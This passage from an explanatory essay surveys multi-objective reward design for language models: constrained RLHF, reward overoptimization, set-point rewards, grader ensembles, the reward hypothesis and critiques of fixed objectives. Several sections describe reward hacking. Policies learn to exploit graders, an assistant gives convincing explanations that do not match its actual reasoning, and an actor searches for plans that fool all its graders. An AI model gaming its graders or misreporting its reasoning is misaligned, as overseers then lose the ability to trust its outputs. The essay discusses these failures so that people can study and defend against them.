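Other researchers have found new things to limit. *LACONIC* (2026) applies the method to answer length. *CAPO* (2026) trains a model to rewrite an AI agent's instructions, with limits on how often the agent uses tools unnecessarily and how often it turns to a human. Each limit has its own λ, which starts at 1 and is capped at 10. The task score is a success rate between 0 and 1, so at the maximum λ, exceeding a limit by 0.1 lowers the reward as much as going from always succeeding to always failing. This penalty is heavy, but the cap on λ limits how large it can get.

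*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group of answers. If training adds the reward and the costs together before this division, changing one λ alters the spread and therefore the influence of every other score. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each score separately before adding them.

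They tested this on grade-school maths problems. The main goal was to shorten the model's answers, while limits kept correctness, formatting and the use of whole-number answers above set levels. On the largest of three models, a rival method that combines the scores without limits shortened answers to an average of 127 tokens (words or pieces of words), but only 76.8% were correct. With limits, answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. The smaller models also got more problems right with limits than with the rival method. An older algorithm that also uses limits got 89.1% right on the largest model but did much worse on the smaller two.

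Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, so training on a weighted combination of the two goals can drift towards brevity. This experiment is good evidence that a limit can prevent that. The researchers' driving experiment shows that setting a limit does not guarantee that the model will meet it. In that experiment, a model planned a car's route under limits that required 99% compliance with each of several safety rules. On difficult test scenes from real roads, the model stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time, up from 78.9% before this training but well short of 99%.

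*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the Peking University method has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy the limit, and adds a probabilistic one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the mathematical results for an adjustable λ apply to an average over the policies that training passes through, but developers deploy a single policy and cannot usefully average the parameters of large models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the last policy that training produces.

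*Certifiable Safe RLHF* addresses this by keeping λ fixed and penalizing the policy only when the average cost exceeds the limit. This also removes the bonus that the usual formula gives a policy for being safer than necessary. In round 3 of the example above, the average cost was 0.4 below the limit and λ was 1.8, so the bonus was 0.72.

All these guarantees apply to the measured cost. If the cost model assigns a low cost to a dangerous answer, a policy can satisfy the limit and still do harm. Newer methods often don't solve this problem. For instance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the limit while the model answers a user, which reduces the task to finding the right λ, but it assumes fixed reward and cost models.

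### Limits on the reward itself

The Peking University team limited harm but maximized helpfulness. Their helpfulness model was still a proxy, and training could push its score past the point where it was useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, proposed limiting the rewards too.

They use "proxy point" to mean the level beyond which a reward stops tracking quality. Suppose people rate a model's answers 5, 7, 8 and 6 when a reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The proxy point is then around 3, so training should raise the score to 3 and stop there.

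Moskovitz and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model, write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched what the person in the transcript said next. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. Because human ratings would have been expensive, the researchers used an average of other measures of the text's quality and variety as the ground truth.

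The researchers trained models on one reward at a time and measured the ground-truth score during training. With each reward, the score rose and then fell. They then fitted a smooth surface to the ground-truth score as a function of both rewards and found its peak. Because the rewards are correlated, this peak was not at the values where the score had peaked for each reward alone. In later training, thresholds taken from the joint peak worked better than the separate ones.

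The next step was to train towards these levels. The main training objective was now to keep the model close to its original behaviour, with the two rewards as constraints. One version required each reward to reach at least its proxy point, and another required it to match that point exactly. In the second version, the multiplier could become negative, so that training lowered a reward that had risen above its proxy point.

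Both versions ended with better ground-truth scores than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the exact version did slightly better. The comparison was fairly even, because the fixed-weight method had ten trial runs to find its best weights, the same number the researchers used to find the proxy points. The exact version also held up better than the fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. A third version, which raised both rewards as far as upper limits allowed, did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

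The results depended heavily on where the limit was set. Thresholds 10% below the proxy points sped up early progress but led to a lower final score. Thresholds 10% above them pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and also gave worse results.

Finding the thresholds took several complete training runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method. With two thresholds to set, this method keeps three candidate pairs. It trains the model towards a pair, gets a ground-truth score for the result, and gradually replaces bad pairs with better ones. This saved a lot of computation, although one search settled on a local maximum instead of the highest one.

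In this version, the limits themselves change during training, which goes further than adjusting λ. But the standard for deciding which limits are better stays fixed. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true measure, perhaps by occasionally pausing training to ask human evaluators. If the evaluators reward confident errors, the search will choose limits that allow them. The experiment was also small, with two rewards and a narrow range of workable limits. A system with twenty rewards would have to search over twenty limits at once.

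### When too much counts as failure

Aiming for an exact level resembles homeostasis, in which the body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and hydration within healthy ranges by correcting both excesses and shortfalls. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta point out that an excess harms the objective an organism would be maximising. Drinking too much water is bad for hydration itself, besides taking time away from finding food.

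A set-point reward captures this by falling on both sides of a target. For an agent that needs 10 units each of food and water, it could be:

reward = −(food − 10)² − (water − 10)².

Holding 10 of each earns 0, the highest possible reward. Holding 16 of food and 4 of water earns −72. A plain sum would be 20 in both cases.

Rewards for money and other things without a natural upper limit need a formula in which each extra unit counts for less, as gains do in soft maximin. If the reward is the sum of the amounts' square roots, then 9 and 9 give a reward of 6, while 18 and 0 give about 4.2. Pihlakas and colleagues also mention goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes. If there are ten right shoes and one left shoe, an eleventh right shoe adds nothing.

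In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built small simulated worlds to test whether agents respect such limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) then tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simpler, text-only versions. At each step, the model read the current levels, chose an action and received a reward. In the set-point tests, the reward fell if a level was too high or too low. Each test had 10 trials of 100 steps.

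With one set-point, both models mostly kept the level close to it. With two, they often started well but then began to maximise one level, although the reward penalised the excess. One model even increased its consumption at each step. Sometimes the models also stopped correcting the other level, even though the two were independent and they could have managed both. In a separate test with diminishing returns, both models frequently maximised one objective and neglected the other. An explicit hint to balance the two helped a good deal, but the models still failed occasionally.

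The models were told about these rewards in conversation but were not trained on them. The tests therefore show that describing a set-point to a model and reporting its rewards may not be enough to make it hold the set-point over a long task. They don't show whether training on set-point rewards would work. Both models are also small and date from 2024, and current models may do better. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that developers' habit of adding rewards together teaches models to maximise one thing, but they also suggest that a model may repeat patterns from its own recent actions. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

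Set-points have their own limits as a safety measure. An agent with a target of exactly 100 paperclips has no reason to make a million, but it might still build a fortress around its 100 to make sure none goes missing. The safety of a set-point also depends on a person choosing the right number. An agent with a water target of 20, when 10 is healthy, will reliably keep itself overhydrated.

### Several graders and the lowest score

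Limits reduce the pressure to raise each score, while several graders are meant to make the scores harder to exploit. An answer with a fabricated citation might score well with a grader that checks style but fail with one that looks up the source.

Requiring several graders to agree can greatly reduce the number of bad answers that get through. Suppose each of three graders wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only one bad answer in a thousand. But if they make exactly the same mistakes, the second and third graders add nothing, and one in ten still gets through. How close real graders come to either case has to be measured.

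Even if the graders make independent mistakes, passing one bad answer in a thousand may be too many, because training searches for answers that earn high rewards. If a policy produces 10,000 bad answers during a run, about 10 will pass all three graders. Those answers earn high rewards, so training makes similar ones more common, and the share of bad answers that pass rises above one in a thousand. Several graders make an exploit rarer at the start and may delay its discovery, but training can still find it.

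The protection also depends on the combination rule. In this invented example, an honest answer competes with one that fools two graders out of three:

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | **6** |
| Exploit | 10 | 10 | 1 | **7.0** | 1 |

The exploit has a higher average score than the honest answer because its two inflated scores outweigh its one low score. Its minimum score is lower, however, so using the minimum as the reward favors the honest answer. The policy then gets a high reward only for answers that every grader scores highly.

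This lets any one grader veto an answer, even if that grader is faulty. If the third grader gave 1 to every answer that contained a semicolon, the policy would learn to avoid semicolons regardless of the other two graders' scores. Calibration is also a problem again, since a 6 from one grader may not mean the same as a 6 from another.

Strict rules can also make learning harder. In the driving benchmark that Girgis and colleagues used, the overall score drops to zero if the car breaks any one of four rules, such as the rule against causing a collision. When they trained directly on this score, the model's result on the real-world scenes fell from 0.651 to 0.612. Training with separate limits instead raised it to 0.774. If every attempt in a group breaks some rule, they all score zero, so GRPO treats a near miss the same as a disaster. A minimum over graded scores is less severe, because an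 answer can gain a little by improving its weakest part.

Adding graders also cannot fix a bad formula for combining their scores. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as a property of the combined score, not of any individual reward. The maths experiment gives a mild example. A program can accurately count an answer's length and check the answer against the known solution, but a combination of the two measurements may still favour short answers that are more often wrong.

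### From several grades to one number

The formula is easy to see in commercial training tools, such as what OpenAI calls a multigrader. In OpenAI's name-and-email example, a correct name gets a grade of 1, a wrong email address gets 0, and the average is 0.5. That is still more than an answer with both wrong would get. If the customer replaced the average with the minimum, both answers would get 0. An answer with a correct email address and a slightly misspelt name graded 0.8 would get 0.9 from the average and 0.8 from the minimum.

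According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers who can still use the company's fine-tuning service will not be able to start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Other training tools also let users combine graders. Microsoft's fine-tuning service requires a single grader, but it can be a multigrader. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, accepts a list of reward functions and adds up their results, skipping any that do not apply to the task.

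OpenAI's formulas can even imitate a limit. With one grader for quality and another for harm, a customer could write:

quality − 2 × max(0, harm − 0.1).

An answer with a harm grade of 0.1 or less receives no penalty, while one with a grade of 0.4 receives a penalty of 0.6. Unlike the limit in the Peking University design, this one applies to each answer separately, so harmless answers cannot make up for a dangerous one. The multiplier of 2 serves the same purpose as λ, but it is fixed. The formula uses only the current answer's grades, so the multiplier does not increase if too many answers break the limit. Somebody would have to notice, choose a larger number and train again. With an adjustable λ, the algorithm would make that change, but a person would still have to choose the limit of 0.1.

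OpenAI also warns customers that models sometimes learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. It recommends comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, since a model that has hacked the grader will get high scores from it and low ones from the experts. The experts play the same role as the ground-truth scorer in the search for proxy points, and the comparison can catch only faults the experts notice.

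## The view that one number can express any consistent goal

Some leading reinforcement learning researchers think that using separate objectives changes only how a goal is expressed. In their view, people who want several things and choose consistently among them are already using a single scale, even if they haven't written it down. Vamplew and colleagues recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Richard Sutton, responding to their 2015 talk, denied that multi-objective problems exist.

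### The reward hypothesis

Sutton had already proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes, an agent can pursue it by maximising the expected sum of a single number that it receives over time. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the separate claim that an agent learning to maximise one reward in a complex enough environment would acquire abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence because it needed them to earn that reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they are and encourage young children to make less mess. On goals, they wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. A person can also supply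 the reward directly, for instance with a thumbs-up, which helps when nobody can define the goal beforehand.

Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective learning as a special case of a general problem. They argue that a method for a special case usually doesn't carry over to other cases, while a method for the general problem covers the special cases too. Their main example is the board game Go, where researchers once studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had trouble fitting the parts together. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it learned all of these skills together.

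This is good evidence that one reward can produce many abilities, but Go players already agree on what counts as winning. Advocates of separate rewards can also reply that multi-objective learning is the more general problem, because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry.

The claim about ability doesn't require a sensible reward either. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more pebbles, it might study the tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation. The agent would be highly capable, but its goal would leave out nearly everything people care about. The argument that one number can include everything people care about rests on a theorem from decision theory.

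### Four conditions for consistent choice

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when a set of preferences fits on a single scale. Their four conditions, or axioms, cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes, since most actions have uncertain results.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, discuss a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. In a simpler version with invented figures, every trip ends with the taxi arriving on time, arriving 20 minutes late, or denting its bumper.

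Completeness requires a judgment on every pair of options. The taxi company must prefer lateness to a dent, prefer a dent to lateness, or regard them as exactly equally bad. It can't treat the two as incomparable.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If the company prefers punctuality to lateness and lateness to a dent, it must prefer punctuality to a dent.

Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when the same outcome is mixed into both with the same probability. If the company prefers lateness to a dent, it must also prefer a 10% chance of lateness to a 10% chance of a dent, when the taxi would otherwise arrive on time.

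Lateness ranks between arriving on time and denting the bumper, so continuity requires that some gamble between those two outcomes be exactly as good as certain lateness. Suppose that for this company, that gamble is a 95% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of a dent.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the better option always has the higher average utility. For the taxi, let arriving on time be worth 100 and a dent 0. Lateness is as good as the 95–5 gamble, so it is worth 95. A cautious driving style that is on time for half its trips and late for the rest averages 97.5. A fast style that is on time for 96% of trips and dents the bumper on the other 4% averages 96, so a consistent company must choose the cautious style.

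The averages work because independence lets the company swap each late trip for the gamble it considers equally good. The cautious style then becomes a 97.5% chance of arriving on time and a 2.5% chance of a dent, compared with 96% and 4% for the fast style. Both are gambles between the same two outcomes, so the cautious style is better because it has the lower chance of a dent.

Nobody asked the company how many late trips are as bad as one dent, but its answers about gambles imply that the number is 20, since a late trip loses 5 points and a dent loses 100. Those answers already set the exchange rate that designers of weighted sums struggle to choose. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that utilities and rewards get their meaning only from the preferences they represent. Rescaling the points to run from 0 to 1 would lead to the same choices, just as the warmer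 of two days is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### When a reward for each step is enough

Utility scores a complete history, such as a whole trip. Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward for each step that depends only on the current situation and action. This is called a Markov reward. Designers could define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but calculating that change might require remembering everything that happened earlier.

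Suppose the taxi can drive to the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and the company wants it to return by the other route. Let b be the reward for returning by the bridge and t the reward for returning by the tunnel. If the taxi went out by the bridge, returning by the tunnel must have the higher reward, so t > b. If it went out by the tunnel, the same reasoning requires b > t. No values of b and t satisfy both conditions.

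A remedy is to include the outward route in the description of the situation. "Returning after taking the bridge" and "returning after taking the tunnel" then count as different situations, each with its own rewards.

Bowling and colleagues identified a fifth axiom that separates the two kinds of case, called temporal γ-indifference. Take any two futures and put the same step in front of both. The strength of the preference between them must change by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the added step. Utility then follows a simple formula:

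utility of a step and what follows = r(step) + γ(step) × utility of what follows.

If a step has a reward r of 2 and a γ of 0.9, futures worth 10 and 5 become worth 11 and 6.5, so the step multiplies the gap between them by γ, from 5 to 4.5. The company with the two routes breaks this rule. It has no preference between the bridge and the tunnel on their own, but once the taxi has driven out by the bridge, the company prefers the tunnel. The rule can't produce that preference, because multiplying a gap of zero by γ still gives zero.

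Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward, combined with such a factor for each step, represents them. They also gave an efficient way to construct the reward from the preferences. The result extends to AI training, where the designer has the preferences and a separate agent does the learning.

The plain sum in Sutton's wording is more demanding because it requires γ to be 1 at every step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) calls the corresponding condition additivity. Under additivity, earlier events never change how strongly someone prefers one continuation to another.

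### What follows for several objectives

A self-driving taxi might keep separate scores for safety, punctuality and energy use. If its choices among outcomes and gambles satisfy the four axioms, maximizing the expected value of a single utility function would lead to exactly the same choices. The separate scores may make the taxi easier to inspect or adjust, but it still acts as if it had one fixed target.

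Adjustable weights don't necessarily change this. The car that switched driving styles when fuel became more expensive followed one formula throughout, counting 30 cents for each minute and the current price for each litre. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues against the reward hypothesis on other grounds, but accepts that having several drives doesn't refute it and that context-dependent weights can become part of the state.

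Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply similar reasoning to a reward that changes during learning. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into one reward, then adjust the combination when the user reports being dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton note that the user's feedback can count as the single overall reward, which the adjustable reward is used to increase. The rule for adjusting the reward would then be part of one larger target. This works if the user's standard for being satisfied stays the same. If the user comes to want something different, the old and new preferences may conflict, and the theorem applies only to one consistent set of preferences at a time.

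The conclusion also depends on the axioms, and some multi-objective designs violate them. Bowling and colleagues show that an upper limit on an average quantity can violate independence and continuity. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* concludes that the hypothesis fails, based on multi-objective and risk-averse tasks.

A defender could avoid such counterexamples by defining goals as behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that if the goal is for an agent to follow a particular policy, a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for any other will express it. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right policy. The theorem is more useful because it starts from preferences about outcomes, which can guide an agent in situations where nobody has worked out what to do.

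Even so, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only that a suitable number exists for someone with consistent preferences over every outcome and gamble, not that designers can find it. The taxi company had three outcomes and knew its break-even point. The outcomes of a chatbot's answer include everything that users might do with it, and few people could say what risk of serious harm they would accept for a slightly more helpful reply. *Reward is not enough* grants that the right reward function may exist but questions whether it is worth looking for, since it may keep changing and there are infinitely many candidates. Any reward that designers write down is still a proxy, and training can exploit its errors.

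### Goals whose parts people cannot compare

The main reply accepts the theorem but questions the axioms, particularly completeness. David Abel, who helped prove the result about Markov rewards, argues with Ho and Harutyunyan in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, and so excludes goals whose parts can't be compared. Happiness and justice may be incomparable, as Isaiah Berlin thought many human values were, and so may a walk on the beach and breakfast. Abel and his colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length.

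Critics also object to independence, citing the economist Maurice Allais's puzzle. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options turns the first pair into the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the $1 million option in the first pair to prefer it in the second, so no utility function can represent both choices.

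An agent that sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other need not be indifferent between them, although a defender of completeness might argue that it must be, since it always has to do something. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a counterexample in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as they would prefer the larger of two pots of money. But they may still have no preference. A single scale can't represent this, because two options without a preference between them must have equal scores, and any improvement to one would then give it the higher score.

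A better defence is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could lose money. An agent that has the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that nothing forces the agent to make both swaps. It can make it a rule to refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would keep the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. This protects an agent that knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, so the risk of losing money doesn't show that every capable agent must have complete preferences.

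The defender can still assign utilities afterwards, ranking the album at least as high as the egg and the dollar together, and the egg alone below both. These utilities fit what the agent did, but the defender could not have used them to predict the first swap, because the agent's goal left that choice open.

Several scores can represent such a gap directly, which a single utility can't do. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a set of utility functions that gives a clear preference only when all of them agree. If one function ranks the egg well above the album and another does the reverse, an extra dollar doesn't resolve the disagreement.

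Defenders can reply that many apparent gaps are only uncertainty, which more thought or information would remove. Chang's remark also helps them, since a taxi company has a definite purpose that may provide a basis for comparing two outcomes. This argument is more convincing for a taxi than for a general assistant. But there is some evidence that the gaps are real. The same paper reports research in which people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than standard rational choice.

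Training data usually hides any such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that annotators generally have to pick one answer and can't say that the two are incomparable. If their forced choices split evenly, a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula gives the answers equal scores, as it would if everyone thought they were equally good. A slight improvement to either answer would then raise its score above the other's.

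Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what they give up by using rewards, not to abandon them. Single-number rewards also have practical advantages. Abel and Ho note that Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, an efficient way of planning many steps ahead, while their survey lists lexicographic goals as lacking that support. An agent whose utility functions rank its options differently still has to act, so its designers must give it a way to choose, such as a default, a coin toss or a question to the user.

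## The view that several fixed targets are still fixed targets

Some critics of multi-objective training think this need for a default, a coin toss or a question shows that keeping objectives separate only postpones weighing them against each other, since the system must eventually act on one choice. Spizzirri (2026) makes this argument in *The Specification Trap* as part of a wider case against AI systems that optimise towards any fixed formal object, whether a reward function, a written list of principles or a learned model of people's preferences.

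Spizzirri accepts specifications in general, since every government and moral code relies on them. Problems begin at what Spizzirri calls closure, when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. A closed specification is often good enough for a tool that does one job under supervision, but Spizzirri warns about autonomous systems capable enough to change the world their designers wrote the specification for.

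### Three problems that make each other worse

The argument starts from David Hume's observation that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. A preference label records only the fact that an annotator chose answer A over answer B, whether because of a deep moral commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misreading of the question. More labels give a better estimate of how often people choose A, but they don't show whether people should choose it.

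Designers can try to bridge Hume's gap between facts and values by assuming a moral framework, such as that people have utility functions and an AI should serve them, and using the data only to estimate those functions. Spizzirri answers that the framework is itself a moral commitment, so the gap remains. That seems right, but a parliament or a person's conscience needs moral premises too. Hume's gap means that somebody has to supply values that the data can't, but it is no reason to prefer changing values over fixed ones. Spizzirri also accepts that newer preference data has no more moral authority than older data.

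If objective moral facts exist, the problem would be to estimate them. But philosophers who believe in them disagree about what they are, and Spizzirri asks how anyone would know that a reward model reflected those facts rather than a biased sample of human behaviour.

The next step relies on Isaiah Berlin, whom critics of the completeness axiom also cite. On Spizzirri's reading, Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty often have no common measure. On this view, better surveys or longer reflection would not reveal the correct exchange rate between free expression and safety, because there isn't one. A utility function puts every outcome in a single order, so it has to weight such values arbitrarily or leave some of them out. Switching between orders to suit the context may make the preferences circular.

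People have proposed settling such conflicts with a higher-level rule, such as "safety comes first when lives are at stake". Spizzirri replies that these rules are also values, and that people disagree about them for the same reasons. This step depends on Berlin being right. Spizzirri says so at one point, but elsewhere writes that Berlin's critique shows the utility-function assumption to be false. The critique can't show that, because Berlin's position, though influential, is disputed.

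Objectives may also change their meaning. In classical AI, the frame problem is how a program works out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Spizzirri extends this to values, arguing that no fixed list of values can account in advance for the situations that an AI system will create. For example, developers might train an assistant to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later versions might learn to give clear and convincing explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. "Transparent" would then have two meanings, and developers couldn't use the original training target to tell them apart. Consent could split in the same way if users approve actions that they would have refused before the assistant built an emotional rapport with them.

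The familiar workarounds are more behavioural data for the gap between facts and values, several objectives for pluralism, and continual learning for changing meanings. Spizzirri's main claim is that these workarounds undermine one another. Data about people's choices is a poor guide to what they ought to value if their values conflict and have no common measure. Several objectives can represent the conflict, but somebody must choose them, and the data doesn't determine which ones. Then the system changes the world, and both the data and the chosen objectives go out of date. Spizzirri offers this as a reason to think that the known fixed designs fail in ways that compound, not as a proof that every fixed design must fail.

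### Choosing from the Pareto frontier

Spizzirri grants that a Pareto frontier improves on a single score, because it can represent conflicting values without ranking them. The difficulty comes when the system acts. A content moderation system might balance freedom of expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy, and its designers might keep hundreds of policies that trade these off differently. But when a post comes in, the system either removes it or leaves it up, so it has to follow one of those policies.

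Spizzirri considers three ways to pick that policy and objects to each. An implicit weighting brings back the common measure that the frontier was supposed to avoid. If the choice is arbitrary, the system can no longer be said to follow human values. Asking a person about every decision is too slow for a large system, and each answer is another fact about what somebody chose, so it doesn't close Hume's gap between facts and values.

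The objection to arbitrary choice is the weakest of the three. If two policies really are incomparable, neither is the better one, so picking either does not go against anyone's values. Picking at random from the entire frontier would be reckless, because the frontier includes policies that remove nearly everything. But designers can narrow it first. Here are four invented moderation policies, all of them on the frontier:

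| Policy | Expression | Safety | Total with 40% of the weight on expression | Total with 60% on expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Fairly open | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | **6.6** |
| Fairly cautious | 5 | 8 | **6.8** | 6.2 |
| Strict | 1 | 9 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

Suppose the designers can't name one correct weight for expression but think anything from 40% to 60% is reasonable. At every weight in that range, the fairly open policy beats the permissive one and the fairly cautious policy beats the strict one. That leaves two policies, and reasonable people could defend either. A strict pluralist would object that every weight in the range still sets an exchange rate between the objectives. Even so, the designers have assumed much less than they would by fixing a single weight, and they could now toss a coin between the two remaining policies without risking an extreme result.

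Asking people may also be more practical than Spizzirri suggests. Nobody can rule on a million posts a day, but a platform's managers could set priorities once for each use, perhaps stricter for a children's forum than for a political one. Some of the designs described earlier already accept weights in this way. Spizzirri could rightly reply that the priorities then act as weights, but these weights are visible and somebody is answerable for them. A more serious difficulty is that people set priorities with certain cases in mind. Managers who put safety first because of scams may not have considered footage of a war crime, which is disturbing but important evidence. The system could refer a post to a person only when the two remaining policies disagree about it, which might be rare enough to manage.

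None of this helps if the frontier has the wrong objectives. Spizzirri points out that a Pareto frontier is defined over a fixed set of objectives, and that the system's own operation can change what those objectives mean. Suppose two assistants both score 9 for clear explanations, but only one explains how it really reached its answers. They sit at the same point on the frontier, so no choice of weights, coin toss or question about priorities will separate them.

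Designers could add a separate score for faithful explanations, as the review-and-adjust cycle of Vamplew and colleagues would allow. Spizzirri counts each such revision as a new closure, since training then optimises towards the revised list. Spizzirri also argues that retraining on new preference data cannot solve the problem, because people express their preferences in the old concepts. This is less convincing, because people have already noticed the two meanings of "transparent", and annotators who know the difference can judge the two qualities separately if they have some means of checking. The danger is greatest before anyone notices the difference, when training rewards the wrong kind of transparency.

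### Uncertainty about the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has also criticised machines that optimise fixed objectives. In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine an objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. The alternative is a machine that is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences but only the person knows those preferences.

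A small example shows why the uncertainty matters. A household robot finds a pile of old papers and thinks there is an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 20% chance that they are keepsakes, in which case it is worth −20. Leaving them alone is worth 0. The robot can compare acting at once with asking first:

acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

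asking first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is better as long as interrupting the owner subtracts less than 4 points. A robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would expect 10 points either way, so it would have no reason to ask. By the same calculation, an uncertain machine has a reason to let a person correct it or switch it off.

Spizzirri calls this a genuine structural improvement, and the strongest version of an open approach within a closed framework. The objection is that the machine's model allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. Suppose the owner has never decided whether memories matter more than a tidy house, so there is no hidden answer for the robot to discover. The robot's model allows for an owner who puts memories first or one who puts tidiness first, but not one who is undecided, so the robot will treat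 each hesitation as weak evidence for one or the other. The designers also fix the starting probabilities, along with the actions and situations the model can describe.

The designer of an assistance game could meet part of this objection by allowing for incomplete preferences, for instance by giving each possible owner a set of utility functions instead of one. Spizzirri could answer that this larger model is also fixed. But that answer might count against every machine that learns, because its designers must supply some rule for learning. Spizzirri proposes a system whose interactions with people can revise both the values and the concepts it uses to understand them. That system would also start with a rule for making such revisions, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build it.

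The robot in Russell's design still maximises a single expected value throughout, but its designers don't have to write down the right exchange rates beforehand. That may be most of the practical benefit for an owner whose preferences are mostly settled.

### Aiming at the evaluation

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner raised an objection that applies whether or not values have a common measure. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) describes a common design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. Turner and Baker call an actor whose main goal is to get high evaluations a grader-optimiser. They argue that such an agent is aimed at the wrong thing from the start, because an agent that wants high scores for its diamond-making plans doesn't want diamonds.

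They illustrate this with a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard, or make him care about how hard she would judge him to be working. At first, he would behave the same either way. Then the son who cares about her judgment realises that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. If he became far more intelligent, he might find a bizarre sequence of scribbles on a blackboard that would make her give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a sequence.

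Searching through many options makes this worse, through an effect that statisticians call the optimiser's curse. Suppose that every available plan is really worth 5, and that a grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score will usually be one that the grader overrates. The table shows the winner's average score, first with one grader and then with the average of 16 graders whose errors are independent:

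| Plans considered | One grader | Average of 16 graders | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 5 |

The extra graders remove three quarters of the overrating. One reader of the essay proposed something similar, with graders that start from different initial settings or see different information. The actor would look for plans that scored high on average and that the graders agreed on. The reader compared this to a CT scan, which builds a clear image from many partial views. The reader still suspected that a superintelligence could find an exploit.

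A reply in the same discussion raised a different objection to the ensemble. Because none of the graders embodies the goal, the actor still tries to trick them, and each grader has to withstand the tricks. Adding graders doesn't remove this conflict. Turner has also advised against adding graders to rescue the design. The figures in the table are favourable to ensembles because they assume that errors occur by chance, whereas a capable actor could study the graders and look for plans that fool all 16.

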